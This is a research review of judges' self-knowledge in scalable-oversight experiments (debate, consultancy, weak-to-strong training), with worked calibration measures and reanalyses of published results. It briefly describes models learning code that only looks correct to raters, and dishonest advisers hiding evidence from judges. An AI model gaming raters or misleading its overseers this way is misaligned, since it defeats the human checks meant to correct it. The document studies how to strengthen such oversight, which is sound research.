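# Overseer metacognition in scalable oversight experiments

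## What judges do in oversight experiments, and why their self-knowledge may matter

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers train today's models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell whether code will run by reading it. If they reward code that looks right, the model learns to write code that looks right even if it doesn't run.

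Experiments on oversight recreate this gap on a small scale. The experimenters pick questions they know the answers to. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model, does not know the answers and has to give a verdict with help from advisers who know more. The procedure for giving that help is the protocol, and most studies compare how often judges reach the right verdict under different protocols. These averages do not show which judges were sure and which were guessing, or whether those who felt sure had any reason to.

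### What the judge sees and does

In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates between people about short science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. The judge saw the question, two candidate answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations that the software marked as verbatim. A full round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. On each turn the judge wrote questions or comments, put a probability on each answer, and then either ended the debate or took a small penalty for another round.

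Judges in later experiments often have less to do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, showed language-model judges a finished transcript, by default three rounds long. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people read a finished debate and give an answer and a confidence rating before and after. Neither set of judges could question a debater or ask to hear more.

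In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant, with no opponent, before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where one persuasive model faces one person who cannot check it. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The judge alone must also bring out the evidence against the consultant's answer. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

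In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it has chosen itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Roger, who in 2024 described a version in which training also rewards the adviser for convincing the judge. Neither that paper nor Kenton and colleagues' study included this training. Letting the adviser choose the answer makes agreeing with it a good strategy for the judge. The advisers in Kenton and colleagues' study chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. To do better, the judge has to recognize when the adviser is wrong.

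Judges can answer the questions they know and defer on the rest, which takes no skill at cross-examination. This rule works only if they can tell which questions they know. Recchia and colleagues suspect that it explains part of an encouraging 2022 result, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data, they found that on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive.

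In a critique set-up, the judge sees an answer and objections to it, then decides which objections hold. UK AISI's agenda describes one version in which one copy of a strong model points out flaws in another copy's argument, and a second in which weaker models assist the human rater. The agenda lists as an open question whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it slavishly.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor, usually a small model standing in for a person, labels a set of examples. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels and measure whether it is more accurate than its supervisor. The supervisor and the stronger model don't exchange arguments or questions, so any information the supervisor has about its own reliability can reach the stronger model only through the labels, for instance if each label includes a confidence score.

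### Monitoring and control

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on self-assessment in AI-assisted work, defines metacognition as the capacity to monitor, evaluate and regulate one's own thinking. For a judge, this means sensing how likely the current verdict is to be right (monitoring) and acting on that sense (control).

The scoring rule in Michael and colleagues' debates makes the two easy to see. A judge's score was

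log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally put on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Saying 50% at the outset and leaving scores −1. Suppose a judge has read the opening statements and leans 70 to 30 towards one answer, and suppose 70% is a fair estimate. Stopping now gives an expected score of −0.88. If another round would leave the judge 95% sure of one answer or the other, and rightly so, the expected score rises to −0.29, less the 0.05 that the round costs. Checking is clearly worth it, and a judge who stops at this point is settling for a guess.

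A judge can also fail at the earlier step. A judge who feels 95% sure on evidence that warrants 70% sees much less to gain from continuing. If they stop there, their expected score is about −1.35, which is worse than if they had ignored the debate.

Mistakes of roughly this kind were common. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning. Poor monitoring and poor control would both produce that pattern. The probability the judge stated on stopping would help distinguish the two.

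Judges have little to control when the protocol fixes the length of the debate, as in the studies by Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues. A human judge who feels unsure can reread the transcript, but otherwise self-knowledge can improve only the confidence rating, not the verdict. There is therefore no reason to expect metacognition to matter equally under every protocol, and the best place to look for an effect on accuracy is in protocols that let judges choose to check, ask or defer.

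Self-knowledge is also distinct from skill at the task. Two judges may each be right three times in four, but one is confident when right and hesitant when wrong, while the other is equally confident throughout. Average accuracy does not distinguish them. Psychologists have several measures that do, though these do not always give the same result.

### Four ways self-knowledge could affect a result

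Oversight experiments rarely measure this ability, and it could still be at work in their results.

The judges in one arm of a study may know themselves better than the judges in the other. Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for human debate and 74% for human consultancy. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy arm until June, and the mix of participants differed between the two. The judges also differed in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If people with a good sense of their own uncertainty judged more of the debates, some of the ten-point gap is due to the judges rather than to debate. The researchers partially controlled for the imbalance, but they couldn't adjust directly for self-knowledge because nobody had measured it.

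A protocol may also work for some judges and not for others. Debate might most help people who notice that they are unsure and read the arguments accordingly. Carro and colleagues found a hint of this. Judges who started with lower confidence gained roughly four percentage points more accuracy from debate than judges who started with higher confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant at any cutoff they used to divide the groups. Low confidence is also only a rough measure of self-knowledge, since a person who doubts everything also doubts their correct answers.

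The protocol may also change the judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared people's confidence with their accuracy before and after each protocol, using the Brier score. This is the mean squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, where judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, these figures alone cannot separate a change in self-knowledge from a change in how often people were right. They are still a reason to measure self-knowledge before the protocol starts, if the aim is to treat it as something the judge brought to the experiment.

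Finally, researchers may select for self-knowledge without meaning to. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, chose their 21 human judges by how well they agreed with other annotators and by the quality of their explanations. That filter might favour people who can tell which of their verdicts are reliable, or it might equally favour people who think alike. Either way, it probably narrows the range of judges, which makes it harder to see whether self-knowledge makes any difference.

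### An early question, and how far experiments have taken it

Irving and Askell raised the issue of judge quality in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), before most of these experiments existed. They thought of debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have produced and drop a bias once somebody points it out, while a weak judge rewards whichever debater appeals to their bias. Debate might therefore work only above some threshold of judge ability, though Irving and Askell called this threshold only an intuition and did not know whether people are above it.

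Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study, among other questions, "Can we distinguish good judges from bad judges?" and "Can we train people to be better judges?" Their model was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. It had identified amateurs who predicted events better than their peers for years, and had found that brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped similar work might find, train or assemble "superjudges".

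Self-knowledge has only a small part in Irving and Askell's proposal. The filters they suggested for finding good judges compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time, or of known experts. None measures whether the person knows when they are right. A passage in the essay on declining to answer questions that are too hard does include "training judges to understand their own areas of uncertainty" as one option. They also wrote that a filter should ideally work without an independent source of truth, because in real use there will be none. That condition makes self-knowledge attractive as a filter, although they did not draw the connection. Researchers could test judges' self-knowledge on questions with known answers and then rely on the result where answers are unknown, provided the ability carries over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell listed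 as an open question whether judging ability in general carries over in this way.

Seven years later, most of this remains to be done. UK AISI, which credits Irving and Askell for its questions, wants to "harness human metacognition". It asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, call the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined" in their 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*.

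The experiments have collected much of the data needed to study judges' metacognition. Several record judges' confidence, and Khan and colleagues compared individual judges' accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right), finding that judges varied less in debate than in consultancy. But they computed both measures from the same verdicts, so a judge who got lucky scores well on both. Each of the 507 people Carro and colleagues recruited across their experiments judged only one debate, which is too few to show whether someone's confidence tracks the truth. No oversight experiment appears to have measured judges' metacognition on a separate task and then tested whether it predicts how well they judge.

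The nearest attempt, Sinha and Pandey's *Knowing What You Know* (2026), uses company records of 541,621 checks by 483 bookkeepers of an AI model's entries. It argues that calibration, more than speed or experience, decides how much a human reviewer adds to an AI system. Sinha and Pandey divided the reviewers who seldom reversed their own decisions into two groups, by whether more or less than 85% of their corrections survived later review. The survival rates were 99.2% in one group and 5.2% in the other, but much of that contrast follows from how the groups were formed. The bookkeepers also never stated how confident they were, and the paper's calibrated reviewer, who corrects the model when and only when it is wrong, is hard to distinguish from one who is simply accurate. The records do support a narrower point, that quick and steady reviewing is a poor sign of being right, because the low-survival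 group scored higher than the high-survival group on the paper's behavioural measure of expertise.

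## How to measure whether a judge knows when they are right

Three hypothetical judges give verdicts on the same 100 two-answer questions, and each gets 70 right. For each verdict, they also state the probability that it is right. Judge A says 70% every time. Judge B says 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and says 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Judge C gives the same verdicts as B, but says 100% where B says 90% and 80% where B says 50%.

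The three judges are equally accurate. But suppose each hands half the questions, the 50 they are least sure of, to an expert who is right 95% of the time. A is equally sure of every verdict and can only choose at random. A keeps about 35 right verdicts and the expert adds 47.5, so the team reaches about 82.5%. B and C each keep 45 right verdicts, so their teams reach 92.5%. A judge with A's unvarying confidence would have to be right on 90% of questions for their team to match that.

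| Judge | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Area under the curve | Accuracy with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% always | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 82.5% |
| B | 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 | 92.5% |
| C | 100% or 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 92.5% |

Of the three scores in the table, only the area ranks the judges the same way the team results do. Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence is useless for deciding which cases to refer. Judge C's confidence is as useful for this as B's, even though C is badly overconfident.

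### Scores for stated probabilities

With f for the stated probability that a verdict is right, and c for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the Brier score is:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula that splits this score into three parts. Group the verdicts by stated probability, and let aⱼ be the share right among the Nⱼ verdicts given with probability fⱼ. Let a be the share right overall. Then:

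Brier = a(1 − a) + (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(fⱼ − aⱼ)² − (1/N) Σ Nⱼ(aⱼ − a)²

The accuracy term, a(1 − a), is 0.21 for all three judges. The calibration term is 0 for A and B, and 0.05 for C. The last term, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the judge's confidence levels. It lowers the score by 0.04 for B and C, and does not change it for A.

C therefore scores slightly worse than A, and a researcher who picked judges by Brier score would prefer A. The score also rewards accuracy itself. A judge who was right 90% of the time and always said 90% would score 0.09, far better than B, without being able to say which verdicts were more likely to be wrong. Reporting the three terms separately would show which of them had shifted in a change like the one Rahman and colleagues found.

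Expected calibration error isolates the match between confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which is to sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that are right. With fⱼ now the average confidence in bin j:

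ECE = Σ (Nⱼ/N) |fⱼ − aⱼ|

A gets a perfect 0 just by knowing their average accuracy, because the measure does not reflect whether confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts. It is also inflated in small samples, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error. If a perfectly calibrated judge said 90% ten times and 50% ten times, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.10 on average, half of C's.

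Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that an outsider can often fix an AI adviser's calibration afterwards by rescaling its stated probabilities, but improving its ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones usually means changing the adviser. The same applies to the judges here. Anyone who has seen C's record can turn C into B by reading 100% as 90% and 80% as 50%, but no rescaling can turn A into B.

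Until someone does that rescaling, C's overconfidence can still prevent useful referrals. C's team did well because C referred the less confident half of the verdicts, however high the stated confidence was. If the rule were instead to refer every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, C would refer nothing and accuracy would stay at 70%.

### Separating right verdicts from wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability that B and C share and A lacks. The commonest way to measure it starts by choosing a confidence threshold and working out two shares: how many of the judge's right verdicts lie above the threshold, and how many of the wrong ones do. For B, with the threshold anywhere between 50% and 90%, these are 45 out of 70 (64%) and 5 out of 30 (17%). Plotting one share against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, which psychologists call the type 2 ROC. ("Type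 2" refers to judgements about one's own answers, and "type 1" to the answers themselves.)

The area under this curve has a simple meaning. Pick one of the judge's right verdicts and one of the wrong ones at random, and the area is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

Area = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(tie)

An area of 0.5 means that confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly. The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so B and C both get 0.74. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of a participant who says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. Their area is 1, although anybody who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

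The measure requires some wrong verdicts, so it is undefined for the two judges in Michael and colleagues' study who got every human debate right.

A less obvious problem is that the area rises when the questions get easier, even if the judge's self-knowledge stays the same. Fleming and Lau explain this with the example of someone who guesses on every question. Half the guesses are right by luck, so introspection can't identify which ones. On harder tasks, more of a judge's right answers are partly luck. Under the standard model described below, an ideal judge has an area of about 0.67 when they are right 70% of the time, and about 0.86 when easier questions raise their accuracy to 90%.

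The area also rises with task performance in real data. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), Rahnev compared 17 measures on large datasets from simple visual tasks. The area rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models on three tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.9 between the area and task performance. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had a larger area than Mistral-Medium-2508 judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, but Mistral's confidence was more informative once they allowed for task performance.

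This matters for any comparison of protocols. If debate makes questions easier to judge than consultancy does, the area should be larger in debate even if the judges are no better at knowing when they are right.

### d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The usual correction comes from signal detection theory. The theory treats a judge as having a single internal quantity, the weight of evidence, which runs from strongly favouring the first answer to strongly favouring the second. The evidence is noisy. Over many questions it forms one bell curve when the first answer is correct and another when the second is, and the judge picks a side according to where the evidence falls relative to a dividing point. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

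d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is how often the judge picks the first answer when it is correct, F is how often the judge picks it when it is wrong, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A judge who is right 70% of the time and favours neither side has H = 0.7 and F = 0.3, which gives a d′ of 1.05. Another judge might lean towards the first answer and be right on 90% of the questions where that answer is correct but only 50% of the others, so that H = 0.9 and F = 0.5. This judge is also right 70% of the time if the two kinds of question are equally common, but has a d′ of 1.28. The measure separates the ability to tell the answers apart from a habit of leaning one way, but it does not take the judge's confidence into account.

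Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce a real judge's confidence ratings. An ideal judge in this model bases confidence on the same evidence as the verdict, and is more confident the further that evidence falls from the dividing point. For such a judge, d′ and the dividing point determine the type 2 curve, so researchers can work backwards from a real judge's ratings to meta-d′. A program does this by searching for the values of meta-d′, and of the thresholds between confidence levels, that make the observed ratings most probable.

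Because the two quantities are in the same units, dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 1 to mean that the ratings use all the evidence behind the verdicts, and a ratio of 0.7 to mean that they use 70% of it. Rahnev warns against taking this too literally, because other factors, such as a mixture of easy and hard questions, can push the ratio above or below 1.

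Judge B shows how large that effect can be. If B favours neither side, an ideal judge would need a d′ of about 2.08 to produce B's ratings. B's actual d′ is 1.05, so B's M-ratio is about 2, twice the supposed ideal. C's M-ratio is the same, and the program can't fit A's ratings because they are constant. B may exceed the ideal because 50 of the questions were easier than the others and B could see which. B's confidence never changes within each set of 50, so it doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones there, and all of B's self-knowledge would then be knowledge of which questions are hard.

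If a judge is less confident on harder questions, that is enough for deciding which questions to refer to an expert. It is weaker evidence that the judge has unusual insight, because other judges might find the same questions hard and say so. Studies of metacognition avoid this problem by using a single level of difficulty, as Rahnev recommends. Debate experiments can't easily do that with questions about stories or science, so an M-ratio near or above 1 from such an experiment should be interpreted cautiously. Comparing judges on identical questions would at least stop the mix of questions from favouring one of them.

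The M-ratio has other limits. It doesn't measure calibration. It becomes unstable when d′ is near zero, because d′ is its denominator, so Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1, or roughly 69% correct. It also doesn't completely remove the influence of task performance. Rahnev found that it fell by an average of 0.18 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, compared with 2.29 for the area. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it works less well, since that measure fell by 0.58.

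The method also requires a choice between two answers, so it suits debate and the usual form of consultancy, but not a protocol in which the judge writes an answer or gives a mark out of ten. Open-ended answers can be relabelled as right or wrong, but according to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), this makes d′ and meta-d′ functions of the same table of numbers and forces their ratio close to 1 for any judge. For tasks with more than two options, Fleming (2017) suggests in *HMeta-d* using the area instead, which requires watching for differences in difficulty.

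### How many verdicts the measures need

The freely available Python package *metasignal* (2026) uses a plain table of questions, answers and ratings to compute all 17 measures that Rahnev compared. However, debate studies don't have enough verdicts from each judge for these measures.

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 or more for research on differences between people. He checked whether scores from a person's odd-numbered trials agreed with scores from their even-numbered ones. The average correlation across the 17 measures was 0.86 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 50.

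Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, used a wider range of studies and found the M-ratio less reliable than Rahnev later did. The correlation between M-ratios estimated from two halves of a person's data was 0.6 or lower when each half had fewer than 400 trials. Rahnev attributes the difference to the studies Guggenmos used, many of which mixed several conditions or levels of difficulty. Debate questions are mixed too, so Guggenmos's lower figures are probably the better guide.

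Agreement within a session is also an easier test than agreement across days, and a researcher who wants to select judges needs scores that last until the next day. Rahnev had one dataset that could test whether they do, in which 70 people judged over six days whether a grid held more Xs or Os. The table gives the test-retest reliability of two measures. A reliability of 1 would mean that each person's score was the same from day to day, and 0 would mean that the scores showed no lasting differences between people.

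| Trials used for each score | M-ratio | Average confidence when right minus average when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The simple difference in confidence looks much more reliable. But it depends heavily on task performance, which is fairly stable (d′ had a reliability of 0.84 with 400 trials), so much of the measure's reliability may come from skill at the task. People's average confidence was more reliable than any of the metacognitive measures, staying above 0.86 however few trials Rahnev used. So it is easier to measure how confident someone tends to be than how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. These results come from one visual task, and nobody knows how well they carry over to reading arguments.

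Debate experiments fall far short of these numbers, because each judge typically gives between one and a few dozen verdicts. At fifteen minutes a debate, 400 verdicts would take each judge 100 hours. An M-ratio from 30 debates would give almost no information about an individual judge. Guggenmos found that even among studies with up to 200 trials per person, 4% of M-ratios were negative, which makes no sense for a measure of efficiency, and 10% were above 1.5.

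When each person judges only one debate, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, researchers can only pool the ratings and test whether the more confident people were more often right. This doesn't show whether each person is more confident when right, and differences in how people use the scale affect the result.

Some features of debate experiments help make measures of metacognition more reliable. Guggenmos's simulations show that reliability depends heavily on accuracy. At 60% correct, it takes about 1,000 trials to reach a correlation of 0.6 between two sessions, while at 80% correct, 400 to 600 trials give about 0.8. Michael and colleagues' human debate judges were 84% accurate, close to the 80% that Guggenmos recommends. They also gave their verdict and confidence together. Across the studies Guggenmos examined, the M-ratio had an average reliability of 0.83 when people gave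 both at once and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards. The studies also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

Comparing groups of judges takes less data per judge than assessing individuals. Fleming developed a method that fits all participants together, so that even a few ratings from each person help to estimate the group's average M-ratio. In his simulations with 20 people, standard methods often gave false positives with fewer than about 200 trials each, whereas the joint method controlled false positives with as few as about 50. A debate study of that size could therefore test whether judges' average M-ratio is higher under one protocol than another, but it would not have enough data to decide which individual judges to keep.

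Model judges don't have this problem, because researchers can collect as many verdicts from them as they can pay for. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate.

### Scoring a judge claim by claim

Human judges would provide more data if researchers collected many ratings from each debate. Under one informal proposal, the judge would rate the truth of every claim the debaters make, and their confidence in each rating, before choosing a winner. Researchers would then compute d′ and meta-d′ from the claims, with H as the share of true claims the judge accepts and F as the share of false claims the judge accepts. Forty debates with ten claims each would yield 400 ratings. A third AI would also flag claims that seem designed to exploit human biases. The proposal includes no data, so whether any of this works is unknown.

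The proposal equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%, but these benchmarks mix up two kinds of task. When a judge sees one claim at a time and calls it true or false without favoring either answer, the share correct is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 69% for a d′ of 1 and 84% for a d′ of 2. When a judge sees a true and a false claim side by side and has to pick the true one, the share correct is Φ(d′/√2), which gives 76% and 92%. Rating claims one at a time is the first kind of task, so the benchmarks should be 69% and 84%.

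The proposal also treats an M-ratio of about 0.8 as typical of experts, but in the data Guggenmos analyzed, 0.8 was the middle value for ordinary participants in laboratory studies. The proposal takes a low M-ratio as a possible sign of overconfidence, but the measure cannot detect overconfidence, as judges B and C show.

The design itself has harder problems. Experimenters know which answer to a debate question is correct, but someone would have to establish the truth of each claim separately. A dishonest debater may say mostly true things and mislead by omission. The proposal separates truthful claims from manipulative ones, but a claim can be both. A judge could therefore score well on the claims and still choose the wrong winner.

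The 400 ratings would not be as informative as 400 separate trials either. A judge who decides that one debater is lying is likely to doubt everything that debater says, so a single mistake could spoil ten ratings. Claims also vary widely in difficulty, which could inflate the M-ratio as it does for B. A pilot study could test the idea fairly cheaply by checking whether judges' scores on the claims in half of their debates predict their scores on the claims in the other half, and whether either set of scores predicts how often they pick the right winner.

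## Debate and consultancy: whether judges' confidence tracks the truth

Four experiments have asked human judges for their confidence under both debate and consultancy. In each, judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy, by about nine or ten percentage points, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But the experiments differed considerably in who judged and how the researchers asked about confidence.

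| Experiment | Human judges | Verdicts (debate / consultancy) | Accuracy (debate / consultancy) | Confidence scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 19 people who also debated | 154 / 96 | 84% / 74% | Probability on each answer |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 hired annotators | 953 in all | 88% / 78% | Probability, from 5% to 95% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 / 68 online participants | 448 / 448 | 70% / 60% | Rating, from 0 to 100 |
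| Carro and colleagues | 92 / 80 online participants | 92 / 80 | 58% / 49% | Rating, from 0 to 100 |

A judge who has no idea which of two answers is right should give each 50% when asked to split 100% between them. If the same judge is asked to pick an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they might express that ignorance as 0, 20 or 50. Reading these ratings as probabilities means counting a 20 on a correct answer as a large error.

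### Questions about stories

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had good reason to be well calibrated. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student trained in legal argument. They learned the correct answer after each session, and a leaderboard ranked them by a score that penalized confident mistakes. A judge lost 6.6 points for putting 99% on the wrong answer and one point for saying 50%.

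Judges' final verdicts had a calibration error of 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. With GPT-4 as the adviser, the error was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies. Small samples inflate this measure, but that explains little of the gap between the two human protocols. If verdicts were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would still have an error of about 0.06 on 154 verdicts and 0.07 on 96.

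Judges were overconfident in the 90% to 100% range in all four settings. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only four points above the average for all verdicts. Bad questions could account for most of this shortfall if they were as common among confident verdicts as among all verdicts. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated about a tenth of the official answers as arguable and another 3% as wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even an excellent judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

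Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The calibration curves include the probabilities judges gave on every turn, because there were too few final verdicts to fill each confidence band. The curves therefore partly reflect judges' confidence midway through a session, and several data points can come from the same session. GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error on this every-turn measure, apparently because judges often stayed between 50% and 60%, where it is easy to be well calibrated even after learning very little.

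The judges' scores suggest how many points they lost through poor calibration. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the average score was about −0.8 in human debate and slightly below −1 in human consultancy. Equally accurate judges who always gave their average accuracy as their confidence would have scored −0.63 and −0.83. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, yet did no better than if they had always answered 50%, which would have scored −1. A few very confident mistakes could explain much of the shortfall, because the scoring rule penalizes them heavily.

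*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used questions from the same collection of stories, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser and three fixed rounds. The judges got no feedback after their initial training. Without a transcript, people were right 60% of the time. Judges had lower (better) Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, and they were underconfident in debate. The confidence scale stopped at 95%, which limited how overconfident a judge could be and makes the contrast with Michael and colleagues' judges harder to interpret.

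Confidence was still useful for sorting verdicts. When judges read finished debates, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the discarded verdicts were also right, even though the judges had less than 75% confidence in each. Out of every 100 verdicts, the rule would discard about 27 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and keep 4 wrong ones. Whether the rule is worth using may depend on whether an expert can review the discarded cases.

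Signal detection theory gives a rough standard for comparison. An ideal judge with 88% accuracy overall who kept only their most confident 65% of verdicts would be right on about 97% of them. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study came fairly close, although they made about twice as many errors as the ideal judge among the verdicts they kept.

Better self-knowledge can only partly help judges in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge can see much the same thing whether an honest consultant has no contrary evidence to reveal or a dishonest one is hiding it. A judge who understood this would keep their confidence closer to 50%, which would improve their calibration but wouldn't help them decide which consultants to believe.

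### Claims on which judges already had opinions

Judges of questions about unfamiliar stories start with almost no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instead recruited people with strong views about COVID-19. Half accepted mainstream scientific views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both, and judges could ask it questions.

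Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The Brier score moved in the same directions. Subtracting its accuracy term, a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, leaves the calibration term minus the resolution term. This remainder is positive when miscalibration raises the score more than judges lower it by varying their confidence.

| | Brier score | Accuracy term | Remainder |
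|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

Slightly more than half of the improvement with debate came from judges being right more often, and the rest came from confidence that better matched whether they were right. With consultancy, judges were right about as often as before, and almost all of the deterioration came from their confidence ratings becoming much more misleading.

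Both groups' initial scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by always saying 50%, although they were right on more than 60% of the claims. The rating scale partly explains this. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges at each level of initial confidence changed a right or wrong answer and how often they ended up right, which is enough to calculate the judges' starting accuracy.

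| Initial confidence | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 57% → 77% | 49% → 56% |
| 40–70 | 56% → 67% | 55% → 56% |
| 70–100 | 70% → 71% | 69% → 63% |

People who rated their confidence at 40 or below were right about half the time, so they were probably using low numbers to mean "I don't know". But only about 30 of the debate group's 448 sessions began with such a low rating, too few to explain the group's poor opening score. Even if all of those ratings had been 0, replacing them with 50 would improve the score only to about 0.251, so most of the problem must come from people who were too sure. Initial confidence did carry some information, since people who started above 70 were right more often than everyone else, but about three in ten of them were wrong.

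Judges' prior beliefs appeared to make a large difference. Among mainstream judges, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate and fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Among sceptical judges, it rose under both protocols, from 62% to 69% with debate and from 59% to 64% with consultancy. Debate's final advantage was therefore 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics. The 5-point advantage was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

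Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became 20 points more confident on average in consultancy and 10 points more confident in debate. A consultant arguing for the answer a judge already prefers gives the judge more reasons to hold it, and no opponent challenges those reasons.

The debates took place after the consultancies, which weakens the comparison between protocols. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' opening Brier score was slightly worse than the consultancy group's, so they did not start out better calibrated. But they were more practised, and people who engage carefully with arguments may get more out of a debate. Measuring the change in Brier score within each protocol doesn't remove either advantage.

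### One verdict from each person

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by having each participant judge only once. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and wrote questions on which a false general belief would favour the wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks no one has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half of the participants held the false belief. The adviser was Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, they recruited about 690 people and kept 507, mainly excluding those who failed an attention check or finished very quickly.

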